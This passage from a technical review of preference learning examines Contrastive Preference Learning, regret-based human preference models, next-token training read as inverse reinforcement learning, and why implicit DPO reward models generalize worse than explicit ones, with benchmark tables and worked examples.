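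The main competitor, P-IQL, learns a reward from the comparisons and then optimizes it with reinforcement learning on the same fixed data. With numerical input and sparse comparisons, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one when comparisons were dense, and the two were about equal on most tasks when comparisons were sparse. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million additional steps of interaction.

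When learning from images, CPL also used fewer parameters than P-IQL (2.1 million versus 9.6 million) and took less time (10.2 hours versus 16.5 hours). The success rates are somewhat optimistic for all methods because Hejna and colleagues report the best point on each averaged learning curve, and finding that point in practice requires testing the robot throughout training.

The researchers computed the labels for these segments instead of collecting them from people. They trained an expert policy to 100% success and used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret, so the labels satisfied CPL's central assumption by construction. The results show that CPL works when that assumption is true, but they don't test whether people satisfy it. The regret labels did not necessarily put P-IQL at a disadvantage. Given such labels, P-IQL learns an approximation of the optimal advantage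 and uses it as a reward, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage would lead to the same soft-optimal policy.

Generating the labels was difficult because several ways of computing the advantage that should agree in theory disagreed in practice, even with an expert's value function available. The researchers chose one that assumes deterministic transitions, so the experiments didn't test CPL's benefit in environments with random transitions.

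The policies also give only crude information about advantages. Each outputs a preferred movement with a fixed amount of noise, so its log-probability is the negative squared distance from that movement, up to a constant. A mistake of a given size therefore lowers the implied advantage by the same amount in every direction and every state, whether the mistake is harmless or disastrous. A robot with such a policy can still succeed at its task.

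### A hundred or five hundred human labels

Hejna and colleagues also used existing human judgments of simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 judgments for some datasets and 500 for others. These were too few to train on directly, so they first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. Scores near 100 match expert performance. The Preference Transformer is a two-stage method like P-IQL, but uses a transformer network as its reward model.

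| Robot | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Hopper | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly once, roughly tied once and did far worse than both competitors on the walker with 500 labels. Hejna and colleagues suggest that those labels may not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but it is a guess they made after seeing the result.

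### Raters who don't know the best policy

Judging regret requires knowing what the best behavior would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic where people have less expertise. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) add that one reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people can't.

They imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right edge, so the person prefers to see the robot go left. An algorithm that is given the real map, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, infers a large reward on the left.

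The same thing happens with the tool call if a rater wrongly believes that it succeeds 90% of the time. The rater prefers the call to the safe reply with probability 0.644, so the policy learned by CPL makes the call 64.4% of the time instead of 42.9%. Someone who knew the true success rate and assumed the policy was soft-optimal would infer that a success is worth 3.96, when it is worth 2.20.

Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, the reward collected plus the person's estimate of the future reward from where the segment ends. Their algorithm learns the reward and this estimate as separate functions, so the estimate can absorb the person's false beliefs and leave the reward correct. They prove that, under certain conditions, the learned reward ranks the possible futures as the person does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same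 model of choice. The drawback is that the learned reward still has to be optimized, a step that CPL removes.

People may also have the wrong agent in mind when they compare behaviors. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that people judge an action by what they expect this particular agent to do next. For example, a short road along a cliff may be the better choice for a perfect driver but too dangerous for a clumsy one. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, labels that assumed an optimal agent often led to worse policies than labels that accounted for the agent's actual limits.

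The comparison of the opening b with the opening a shows how much these expectations matter:

| What the rater takes into account | Difference in score | Chance of preferring b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward so far | 0 | 0.5 |
| A coin flip for the next token | ln 3 | 0.75 |
| The soft-optimal policy from here on | ln 5 | 0.833 |
| The best next token, ignoring penalties | ln 9 | 0.9 |

With β = 1 and no reference policy, CPL would set the policy's probability of b to whichever number it was given. The reward is the same in all four rows, so anyone inferring the reward from the policy must know what the raters expected.

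*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of CPL, arguing that regret should compare the best possible result with what the policy that produced the segment would achieve, whereas CPL assumes optimal behavior after every action. The paper's method records which policy produced each segment and subtracts a term for that policy's later divergence from the optimal one. If coin flips choose the second token, this term is ln(5/3) after an opening b and zero after an opening a, so the difference in score falls from ln 5 to ln 3, as in the second row of the table.

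Cho and colleagues report significant improvements on MetaWorld tasks, with data from one policy or several. But a person watching a short clip may know little about which policy produced it, so their model also assumes a lot about what raters know. *SP3O* (2026) aims for a compromise between partial return and regret, with a model that includes a form of Q-value but requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

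### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge instead of changing the model to fit people. They used a similar delivery game and told participants the true rewards.

Showing people each segment's regret or partial return moved their judgments toward that quantity, as did teaching them to calculate it. The training in regret did not carry over to a new game with different rewards, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. Even so, in that game the regret model fit the judgments of people with no such training better than the partial return model fit the judgments of people trained on partial return. This supports the 2022 finding, although each group had only ten people.

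Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted judgments toward partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not shift them significantly toward regret.

One experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect on how well regret fit the judgments. A question meant to draw attention to outcomes, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved judgments toward regret. Because nobody predicted this effect and each group had ten people, the experiment is weak evidence about how people treat luck, and CPL's assumption matters most when luck affects the outcome.

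### When the assumption is wrong

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm wrongly assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm then learns an advantage and treats it as a reward. As with P-IQL, this does not harm the policy if the estimate is exact. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this to recover a policy from regret-based preferences.

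The harm appears if the environment changes. An advantage incorporates the old success rates, so if the tool began to succeed 90% of the time, the learned advantage would still favor the safe reply, even though the true reward would favor the tool.

The opposite mistake, in which CPL assumes regret but people judge by partial return, damages the policy immediately. When people compare the openings a and b, they prefer each equally often. CPL therefore gives each a probability of 0.5, although only b can lead to the reward.

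### Extensions

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts Cho and colleagues' method to language models by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty. Plain text has no random transitions, so the argument for using regret there depends on feedback about intermediate reasoning steps. A step, like the opening b, can be good or bad before it yields any reward.

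*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adds a safety constraint to the log-ratio version of CPL. People compare segments and also mark each one as safe or unsafe. The algorithm fits the comparisons subject to the constraint that safe segments should have higher total log-ratios than unsafe ones. In simulated control tasks with synthetic and human feedback, it learned safe policies with high rewards and outperformed existing methods, including some that had access to the true rewards and costs.

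This design makes the policy harder to interpret because the same log-ratios represent both how effective an action is and how safe it is. A low log-ratio could mean that people found the action ineffective or dangerous.

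## Next-token training read as reward inference

Comparisons cost money to collect, but people have already written an enormous amount of text. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a language model to predict such text one token at a time. Inverse reinforcement learning can treat writers choosing tokens like Pittsburgh's taxi drivers choosing turns. Their text is then evidence about a reward, and a model trained to imitate it may already contain an estimate of that reward.

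### One function in place of two loops

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations do well compared with the best alternative. With an entropy bonus and no reference policy, the quantity to maximize is

E_people[ Σ r ] − max_π ( E_π[ Σ r ] + β H(π) )

The first term is the average reward of the human-written text. The second is the highest total of average reward and entropy bonus that any policy could achieve. Maximizing the objective directly takes two nested loops, because every change to the reward requires more reinforcement learning to find the new best policy.

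Divyansh Garg and colleagues removed the inner loop in *IQ-Learn* (2021) by searching over soft Q-functions instead of rewards. The best policy for a given Q-function can be computed directly, since its probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/β). The reward follows from the soft Bellman equation as r = Q − V(s′), the same step that *From r to Q* later applied to comparisons. Garg and colleagues also penalize large rewards. *RIZE* (2025), a paper on imitation learning, describes this as an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the reward.

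### Why the objective becomes maximum likelihood

For text, with no discounting and no penalty on the reward, this objective turns out to be the usual one for training language models. For a fixed reward, the second term is the soft value of the prompt, V(x). Replacing each reward by Q − V(s′) makes the objective for one demonstrated response

Σ ( Q(s, token) − V(s′) ) − V(x)

As in the token-level derivation of DPO, each V(s′) pairs with the next token's V(s), so regrouping the terms gives

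Σ ( Q(s, token) − V(s) ) = β Σ log π(token|s) = β log π(y|x)

The first equality holds because Q − V is β log π when there is no reference policy. Averaging this over the demonstrations gives β times their average log-likelihood. In the four-response example with β = 1 and a uniform reference, V(x) is ln 12. Subtracting V(x) from the reward of bb gives ln 9 − ln 12 = ln 0.75, the log-probability of bb.

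If the discount factor γ is below one, the same regrouping multiplies the log-probability of each successive token by another factor of γ, so the equivalence with ordinary training holds only when γ = 1.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) proves the equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, and *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) applies it to pretraining as well. Both conclude that a trained model's logits are soft Q-values for a reward that explains the training text.

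As with DPO, any policy is soft-optimal for a reward defined by its own log-probabilities. The equivalence between next-token training and reward inference is correct, but it doesn't show that the writers of the training text were pursuing a reward, or that the reward in the logits is a good one.

### Common text as good text

Summing the inferred rewards over a response gives β log π(y|x) + V(x). V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the most probable response has the highest reward. *Generalist Reward Models* states that responses that occur frequently in the training data get higher rewards.

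Suppose people write the four responses with the soft-optimal probabilities for the original reference (0.25 for aa and 0.5625 for bb). A model that imitates them perfectly has log-probabilities of −1.39 for aa and −0.58 for bb. The inferred reward gap is therefore 0.81, while the true gap is 2.20. The inferred gap is too small because the writers' habit of writing aa counts as a preference for it. Using the writers' habits as the reference would recover the right gap, but nobody has a separate record of those habits.

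Rewards for single tokens are even less certain, because maximum likelihood doesn't fix the offset of the logits at each position and so leaves the soft value of each prefix undetermined.

### A temporal-difference term

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the penalty on the reward. Their loss for each token is

−log π(token|s) + β ( log π(token|s) + v(s) − γ v(s′) )²

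where v(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, or the soft value divided by β. The expression in brackets is the token's implied reward, also divided by β. The squared term links the values of successive prefixes, which makes it a temporal-difference term, and it gives the undetermined offsets in the logits a role in the loss. Setting β to zero recovers maximum likelihood. The formula subtracts no reference model.

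The researchers fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models on summaries, math problems and translations. On English-to-German translation, maximum likelihood scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The new loss scored between 33.7 and 35.7 at every β they tried from 0.05 to 1. It also usually produced more varied output. An update with the new loss took about 4% longer than with maximum likelihood for the smallest T5 model and about 31% longer for the largest.

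They also checked whether the inferred rewards track quality. The table gives rank correlations between a response's total reward and its score on the task:

| Task | Measure of quality | Added term | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Grade-school math | Accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Rewards from plain maximum likelihood were almost unrelated to quality. This is strong evidence against reading a reward directly from the logits, though the test is somewhat unfavorable to that approach. The correlations cover whole validation sets, so they compare responses to different prompts, and each prompt's undetermined V(x) adds noise. The comparison also favored the better rewards, because they came from an online version of the method that mixed the model's own samples into the training data at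 a weight of 10%. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that this mixing was important for consistent correlations.

### Endogenous rewards

*Generalist Reward Models* nevertheless takes the reward directly from a trained model's logits, with no further training. The "endogenous reward" of a token is

r(s, token) = β log π(token|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The endogenous reward does not subtract a reference model. The researchers compared it with trained reward models and with methods that prompt a language model to judge the responses. They used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. The endogenous reward and the generative verifier both use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

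| Reward | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model (340B) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward has the highest average, but its lead over the best trained model is only a tenth of a point and comes entirely from chat. In math and code, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong, it is only slightly better than guessing. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, it does no better than chance.

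The theory covers only models trained by next-token prediction, but Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preferences, so its probabilities already reflect judgments of quality. The benchmark result therefore can't establish that pretraining alone produces a good reward.

A better argument for the method is that the probabilities depend on the prompt. A response that is rare on the web may be common after a request for a careful answer. The researchers tested this on preferences from four domains by describing one domain in the prompt. Accuracy was highest, between 63% and 77%, when the description matched the data. Accuracy on academic pairs fell from 77% to 30% when the prompt described entertainment instead. An instruction can therefore change which text counts as good, if the model has learned what text follows such an instruction.

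The implementation departs from the theory by giving later tokens less weight, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. In the math training below, each token's reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, so the first 45 tokens of a long response carry about 90% of the total weight. With unequal weights, the soft values no longer cancel, and the arbitrary offsets in the logits affect the score.

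### What the error bounds assume

*Generalist Reward Models* proves two theorems about the undiscounted reward. Both assume that the writers are soft-optimal for the true reward, with an entropy bonus and no reference policy, which implies that more common text has higher true reward.

Let H be the length of a response, and let ε be the largest difference between the model's and the writers' log-probabilities for any token in any context. By the first theorem, the error in the predicted probability of preferring one response to another is at most βHε/2. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so with β = 1 and 100 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.02. This requires the model to match the writers' probability for every token in every context to within about 2%, including tokens they almost never use.

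The second theorem is the basis for the claim that a model can improve by training on its own reward. An imitator's errors compound, since one odd token creates an unfamiliar context where further errors are more likely. The bound on its shortfall from the writers' average reward therefore grows with H²ε. For a policy that maximizes the endogenous reward, the bound grows only with Hε, because reinforcement learning optimizes the response as a whole. However, both bounds are upper limits, so the smaller one doesn't prove that the second policy is better.

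The policy in the second theorem maximizes reward without any penalty, so it always gives the model's most probable response. If the assumption holds, this can be an improvement. In the four-response example with β = 1 and no reference, people write bb 75% of the time and get an average reward of 1.65, while always writing bb gives 2.20. But if people start from the original reference and β is 2, they write aa 40% of the time and bb 30%, for an average reward of 0.66. Training on the endogenous reward would then produce a model that always writes aa and gets a reward of 0.

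Adding a KL penalty toward the original model softens this effect. If the reward is log π and the penalty has weight β, the soft-optimal formula gives probabilities proportional to π^(1 + 1/β). At the researchers' setting of β = 0.01, the exponent is 101, ignoring their discounting. A response that was 10% more likely than another would become about 15,000 times as likely. Training toward this optimum mainly makes the model favor the responses it already tends to write even more strongly.

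By the same reasoning, repeating the process gives no further gain because, as the paper points out, the trained policy is already optimal for the reward in its own logits.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems using its own endogenous reward. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on the AIME 2024 competition to 10.7 points on Minerva. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one. In the example they print, the untrained model rambles, writes Python code and never finishes, while the trained model solves the problem concisely. Much of the gain could therefore come from better-formatted, more decisive answers. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that even random rewards can substantially improve this model's math scores, so a control with an uninformative reward would have been valuable.

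The paper acknowledges that such training could reinforce a model's biases, since it may reward false or harmful text that fits the patterns the model has learned.

### Subtracting a halfway checkpoint

*Beyond Imitation* also starts from the log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model, but subtracts those of a copy saved halfway through supervised fine-tuning:

r̂(s, token) = log π_SFT(token|s) − log π_half(token|s)

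A policy trained on log-probabilities alone learns to stop early. Subtracting a second model's log-probabilities, as in DPO, removes most of this bias toward short outputs.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them on the same prompts with this reward. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o compared the final models' responses with those of the fine-tuned models, and a 50% win rate means no improvement. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

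| Model | AlpacaEval, halfway copy subtracted | AlpacaEval, nothing subtracted | MT-Bench, fine-tuned model | MT-Bench, halfway copy subtracted | MT-Bench, nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 49.8% | 5.74 | 6.01 | 5.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 46.6% | 6.83 | 7.29 | 6.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0% | 44.5% | 5.23 | 5.65 | 5.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 50.6% | 5.32 | 5.54 | 5.26 |

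With the subtraction, every model improved on both benchmarks. Without it, the reward was the plain log-probability of the demonstrated style of text, and training on it lowered every MT-Bench score. This drop is the clearest evidence that the uniform prior causes problems in practice. The endogenous reward may have avoided the length problem in math because its discounting gives late tokens almost no weight.

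Adding the soft values back into the reward lowered AlpacaEval win rates by two to seven points. In theory this should change nothing, because it is a form of reward shaping. The researchers attribute the drop to noise in the values, which makes sense because maximum likelihood does not determine them.

The equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning doesn't explain why the subtraction works. The paper treats each model's log-probabilities as a shaped version of the task reward. If both were shaped versions of the same reward, subtracting them would cancel that reward and leave only the shaping, which favors no response over any other. The useful signal must therefore come from differences between the rewards the two models imply, which the paper calls "incremental competence". By the soft-optimal formula, r̂ is the reward for which the finished model is soft-optimal relative to its halfway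 copy.

The paper's bound on the reward error has a similar problem, because it divides the policy's error by the strength of a penalty on the reward, but the equivalence with maximum likelihood holds only without a penalty. The proof also assumes that the best policy matches the demonstrations exactly. With a squared penalty, this can happen only if the inferred reward is zero everywhere, which would mean that people choose their tokens uniformly at random.

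### Process rewards from expert solutions

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward network instead of reading rewards from the logits. The network scores every token of a solution to a math or coding problem. These scores are called process rewards, as opposed to an outcome reward for the final answer. The demonstrations are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to 7,000 math problems and 7,000 coding problems, with four solutions per problem.

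Training alternates between the reward network and the policy. The reward network's gradient is observed minus expected, as in the taxi model. It raises the scores of expert solutions and lowers those of solutions the policy writes. Each policy solution gets a weight proportional to exp(r)/π to correct for the policy not yet being optimal, and these weighted samples take the place of the partition function. The policy then trains on the new scores with an entropy bonus. The method does not subtract a reference model.

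In the main experiments, the policy's reward combined the process scores with a check of the final answer, which had 10 to 20 times the weight. The table compares this with training on the check alone and with imitating the expert solutions:

| Model and domain | Before training | Imitation | Answer check only | Answer check and process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, math | 28.4% | 20.6% | 31.7% | 33.5% |
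| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 22.5% | 21.4% | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 30.5% | 25.7% | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 34.0% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 39.8% |

Imitation made the models worse in every row, while a reward learned from the same solutions helped, so learning a reward can extract something useful that imitation does not. However, the smaller model's gain in math is fragile, because two extra correct answers on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points.

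Training on process rewards alone raised the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.6 points, to 59.6%, while training on the answer check alone raised it to 63.6%. But the reward network learned from more than the demonstrations, because the main algorithm adds the policy's correct solutions to the expert data and treats only its failed ones as examples to avoid. Wu and colleagues found that this sorting substantially improved stability and final performance.

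## Implicit and explicit reward models compared

A developer who wants to score responses can train a separate reward network, or train a model with DPO and compute scores from its log-ratios. The two methods can in theory represent the same rewards, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, but the log-ratios often rank new responses less accurately. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

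They keep everything the same except how the model produces the reward. Both kinds of model start from the same language model, train on the same comparisons and minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss. An explicit reward model takes the hidden embedding h(x,y) of the prompt and response and multiplies it by a list of trained weights u, called a linear head:

r(x,y) = u · h(x,y)

An implicit reward model scores a response by β times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, which is the model before this training. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%.

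Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already reported this gap in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They found that DPO's implicit reward fit the training data about as well as an explicit model did, but on five datasets unlike the training data, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Swamy and colleagues saw a similar gap on Reddit summaries.

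### Judging without generating

An intuitive explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model is also a policy. To give correct responses a higher reward, it has to make them more probable, so it must learn both to recognize and to generate them. An explicit reward model only has to recognize them, which may be easier.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's log-ratios can rank responses accurately even if the policy rarely generates correct ones. If every response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect, we can build such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), for some positive margin δ, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio, is then exactly δ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one. But the new policy is at most exp(δ/β) times as likely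 as the reference to generate a correct response. With β = 1 and δ = ln 9, a reference that is correct once in a million tries becomes a policy that is correct about nine times in a million.

The theorem is less reassuring when β is small. By similar algebra, any policy that separates all correct responses from all incorrect ones by δ in implicit reward must multiply the odds of a correct response by at least exp(δ/β). At β = 0.01, the value in most of the paper's experiments, a margin of 0.2 requires the odds to increase by a factor of about 485 million. The policy that started with a one-in-a-million chance of a correct response would then almost always be correct.

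The experiment is therefore important, because it uses that small β. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every graph. Razin and colleagues generated graphs with ten vertices and at least one such cycle. Each comparison paired an ordering of the vertices that forms a cycle with one that doesn't. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 comparisons and tested them on 200 more:

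| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model ranked the test pairs slightly better than the explicit model, although it never produced a valid cycle when given one attempt at each training and test graph. One attempt per graph would miss rare successes, but a model that had learned to find cycles would have found some.

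A likely reason this is possible at β = 0.01 is that the training data contain only comparisons between orderings of vertices. The loss doesn't prevent probability from moving to other text. Similarly, the bad DPO policy in the four-response example fit every comparison of bb with aa while mostly generating ab or ba.

This result doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why two-stage training beats DPO. They compared the quality of the responses that trained policies generate, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may matter there. But that difficulty doesn't explain why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than explicit ones.

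### How training on one response affects another

Razin and colleagues begin their own explanation with how a single training step on one comparison changes the reward of another response. To simplify the analysis, they assume that the hidden embeddings stay fixed, so training changes only the linear head u in the explicit model and only the last layer's vector for each token in the implicit model.

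For the explicit model, the gradient of the loss −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) with respect to u is

−g ( h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) ), where g = σ( r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w) )

A gradient descent step with learning rate η moves u in the opposite direction. The reward of any other response y′ to a prompt x′ therefore changes by

Δr(x′,y′) = η g h(x′,y′) · ( h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) )

The reward rises if the new response's embedding is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. The words in the new response affect the reward only through this embedding. Since embeddings tend to reflect meaning, a model that learns to reward "yes" should also reward "certainly", even if "certainly" never appears in the training data.

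For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the embeddings of the text before each token, multiplied by a coefficient. We add pairs involving the preferred response and subtract pairs involving the rejected response. The coefficient starts at 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. We then subtract the probability of each token in the other's position and add the overlap between the two next-token distributions (the sum, over the vocabulary, of the products of their probabilities).

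Identical tokens always have a positive coefficient. Different tokens tend to have a negative one if each would be likely in the other's place, which is typical of synonyms. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "certainly" with probability 0.4 each, and "no" or "nope" with probability 0.1 each. The overlap is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34. If "yes" is the preferred response and "no" the rejected one, the coefficients are:

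| New response | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.54 | −0.16 | 0.70 |
| certainly | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| nope | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| no | −0.16 | 1.14 | −1.30 |

Training on "yes" alone would push "certainly" down more than "nope". Training against "no" as well offsets this difference, so "certainly" and "nope" fall equally. The implicit model therefore learns to rank "yes" above "no" but learns nothing about their synonyms.

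### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem with the following assumptions:

- The hidden embeddings stay fixed.
- Every response in the training data is a single token.
- Both kinds of model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.
- The test responses are single tokens that never occur as responses in the training data.

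Both models then learn to rank the training pairs perfectly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, however good the embeddings are. Its loss depends only on the difference between the logits of the two tokens in each training pair, so training never changes the last layer's weights for tokens outside the training responses. Any two such tokens therefore keep equal log-ratios, which makes every test pair a tie.

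The explicit model can do much better. Its linear head converges in direction to the max-margin separator, the smallest-norm weight vector that separates every training pair by at least 1. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this separator does. The number of such pairs depends on the embeddings.

Longer responses usually share many tokens with the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme case. It also concerns new responses, not new prompts. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li proved that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalize well to new prompts if the responses are the ones used in training.

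### A test with paraphrased answers

To test the explanation on longer responses, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The four preferred responses agreed, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the four rejected ones disagreed, for example "My judgement: no". The test included paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The researchers trained every parameter, so the hidden embeddings could change.

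| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1 | 0.019 |

These are averages over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when it was phrased in new words.

The result is probably so extreme because of the wording of the paraphrases. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses but none of the preferred ones, so training would have lowered the reward of an opening "My". The theory predicts this kind of superficial cue, but other paraphrases might have brought the accuracy closer to 50%. The experiment shows that an implicit model can fail completely on a simple change of wording, but it does not show that such failures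 are usual.

### Six models on chat and math

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on either 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a dataset of math solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

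| Training data | Test data | Change from training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | Wording | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | Chat, in French | Wording | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | Wording | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardBench math | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
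| Math | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | RewardBench math | Wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit models on every test that kept the domain but changed the wording. In these rows, they did as well or better when the domain changed. The math-trained models of both kinds were also evaluated on the four chat tests, where all averaged below 50% and the explicit models scored slightly higher.

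Both kinds of model reach over 99% accuracy on the training data, so the gap comes from how they generalize. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern also held at other learning rates and values of β.

The chat results are weaker evidence about wording than they first appear. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between six and seven points, so the gap between them stayed about the same as on the original responses, and translation narrowed it. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already differ from the training responses mainly in wording, which would explain why the gap appears even on the original responses. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the paraphrased test less useful for isolating the cause.

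The drop from 97.2% to 51.5% after math training is much clearer. However, people wrote the correct solutions in RewardBench's math pairs and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, so style may help to tell them apart. This could help explain why implicit models trained on chat beat those trained on math by 22 points on the same test.

### Other possible causes

Implicit and explicit reward models also differ in two ways unrelated to the choice of words. An implicit reward depends on the embeddings at every token, while an explicit one uses only the last embedding, which covers the whole response. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with Llama 3.1 8B trained on chat. Explicit models that averaged all the token embeddings behaved like ordinary explicit models, and implicit models without a reference behaved like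 ordinary implicit ones.

They also trained models to answer whether a response is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After chat training, these models scored 71.4% on the original chat test and an average of 66.6% on the reworded ones, much closer to the explicit models' scores than to the implicit models'. Token probabilities can therefore provide a robust reward. The implicit models' weakness seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, which change with every rewording, while "Yes" stays the same.

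None of this explains why implicit models did better on code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Whether the two are interchangeable

The equivalence theorem for DPO is about which rewards log-ratios can represent, not which ones training will find. In the example with "yes" and "no", suppose the hidden embeddings are single numbers: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −0.9 for "nope" and −1 for "no". The table compares an explicit and an implicit model that have both learned a reward gap of 2 between "yes" and "no", with β = 1. The last column gives another set of log-ratios with the same gap.

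| Response | Explicit reward | Implicit reward after training | Implicit reward that matches the explicit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 0.515 | 0.235 |
| certainly | 0.9 | −0.485 | 0.135 |
| nope | −0.9 | −0.485 | −1.665 |
| no | −1 | −1.485 | −1.765 |

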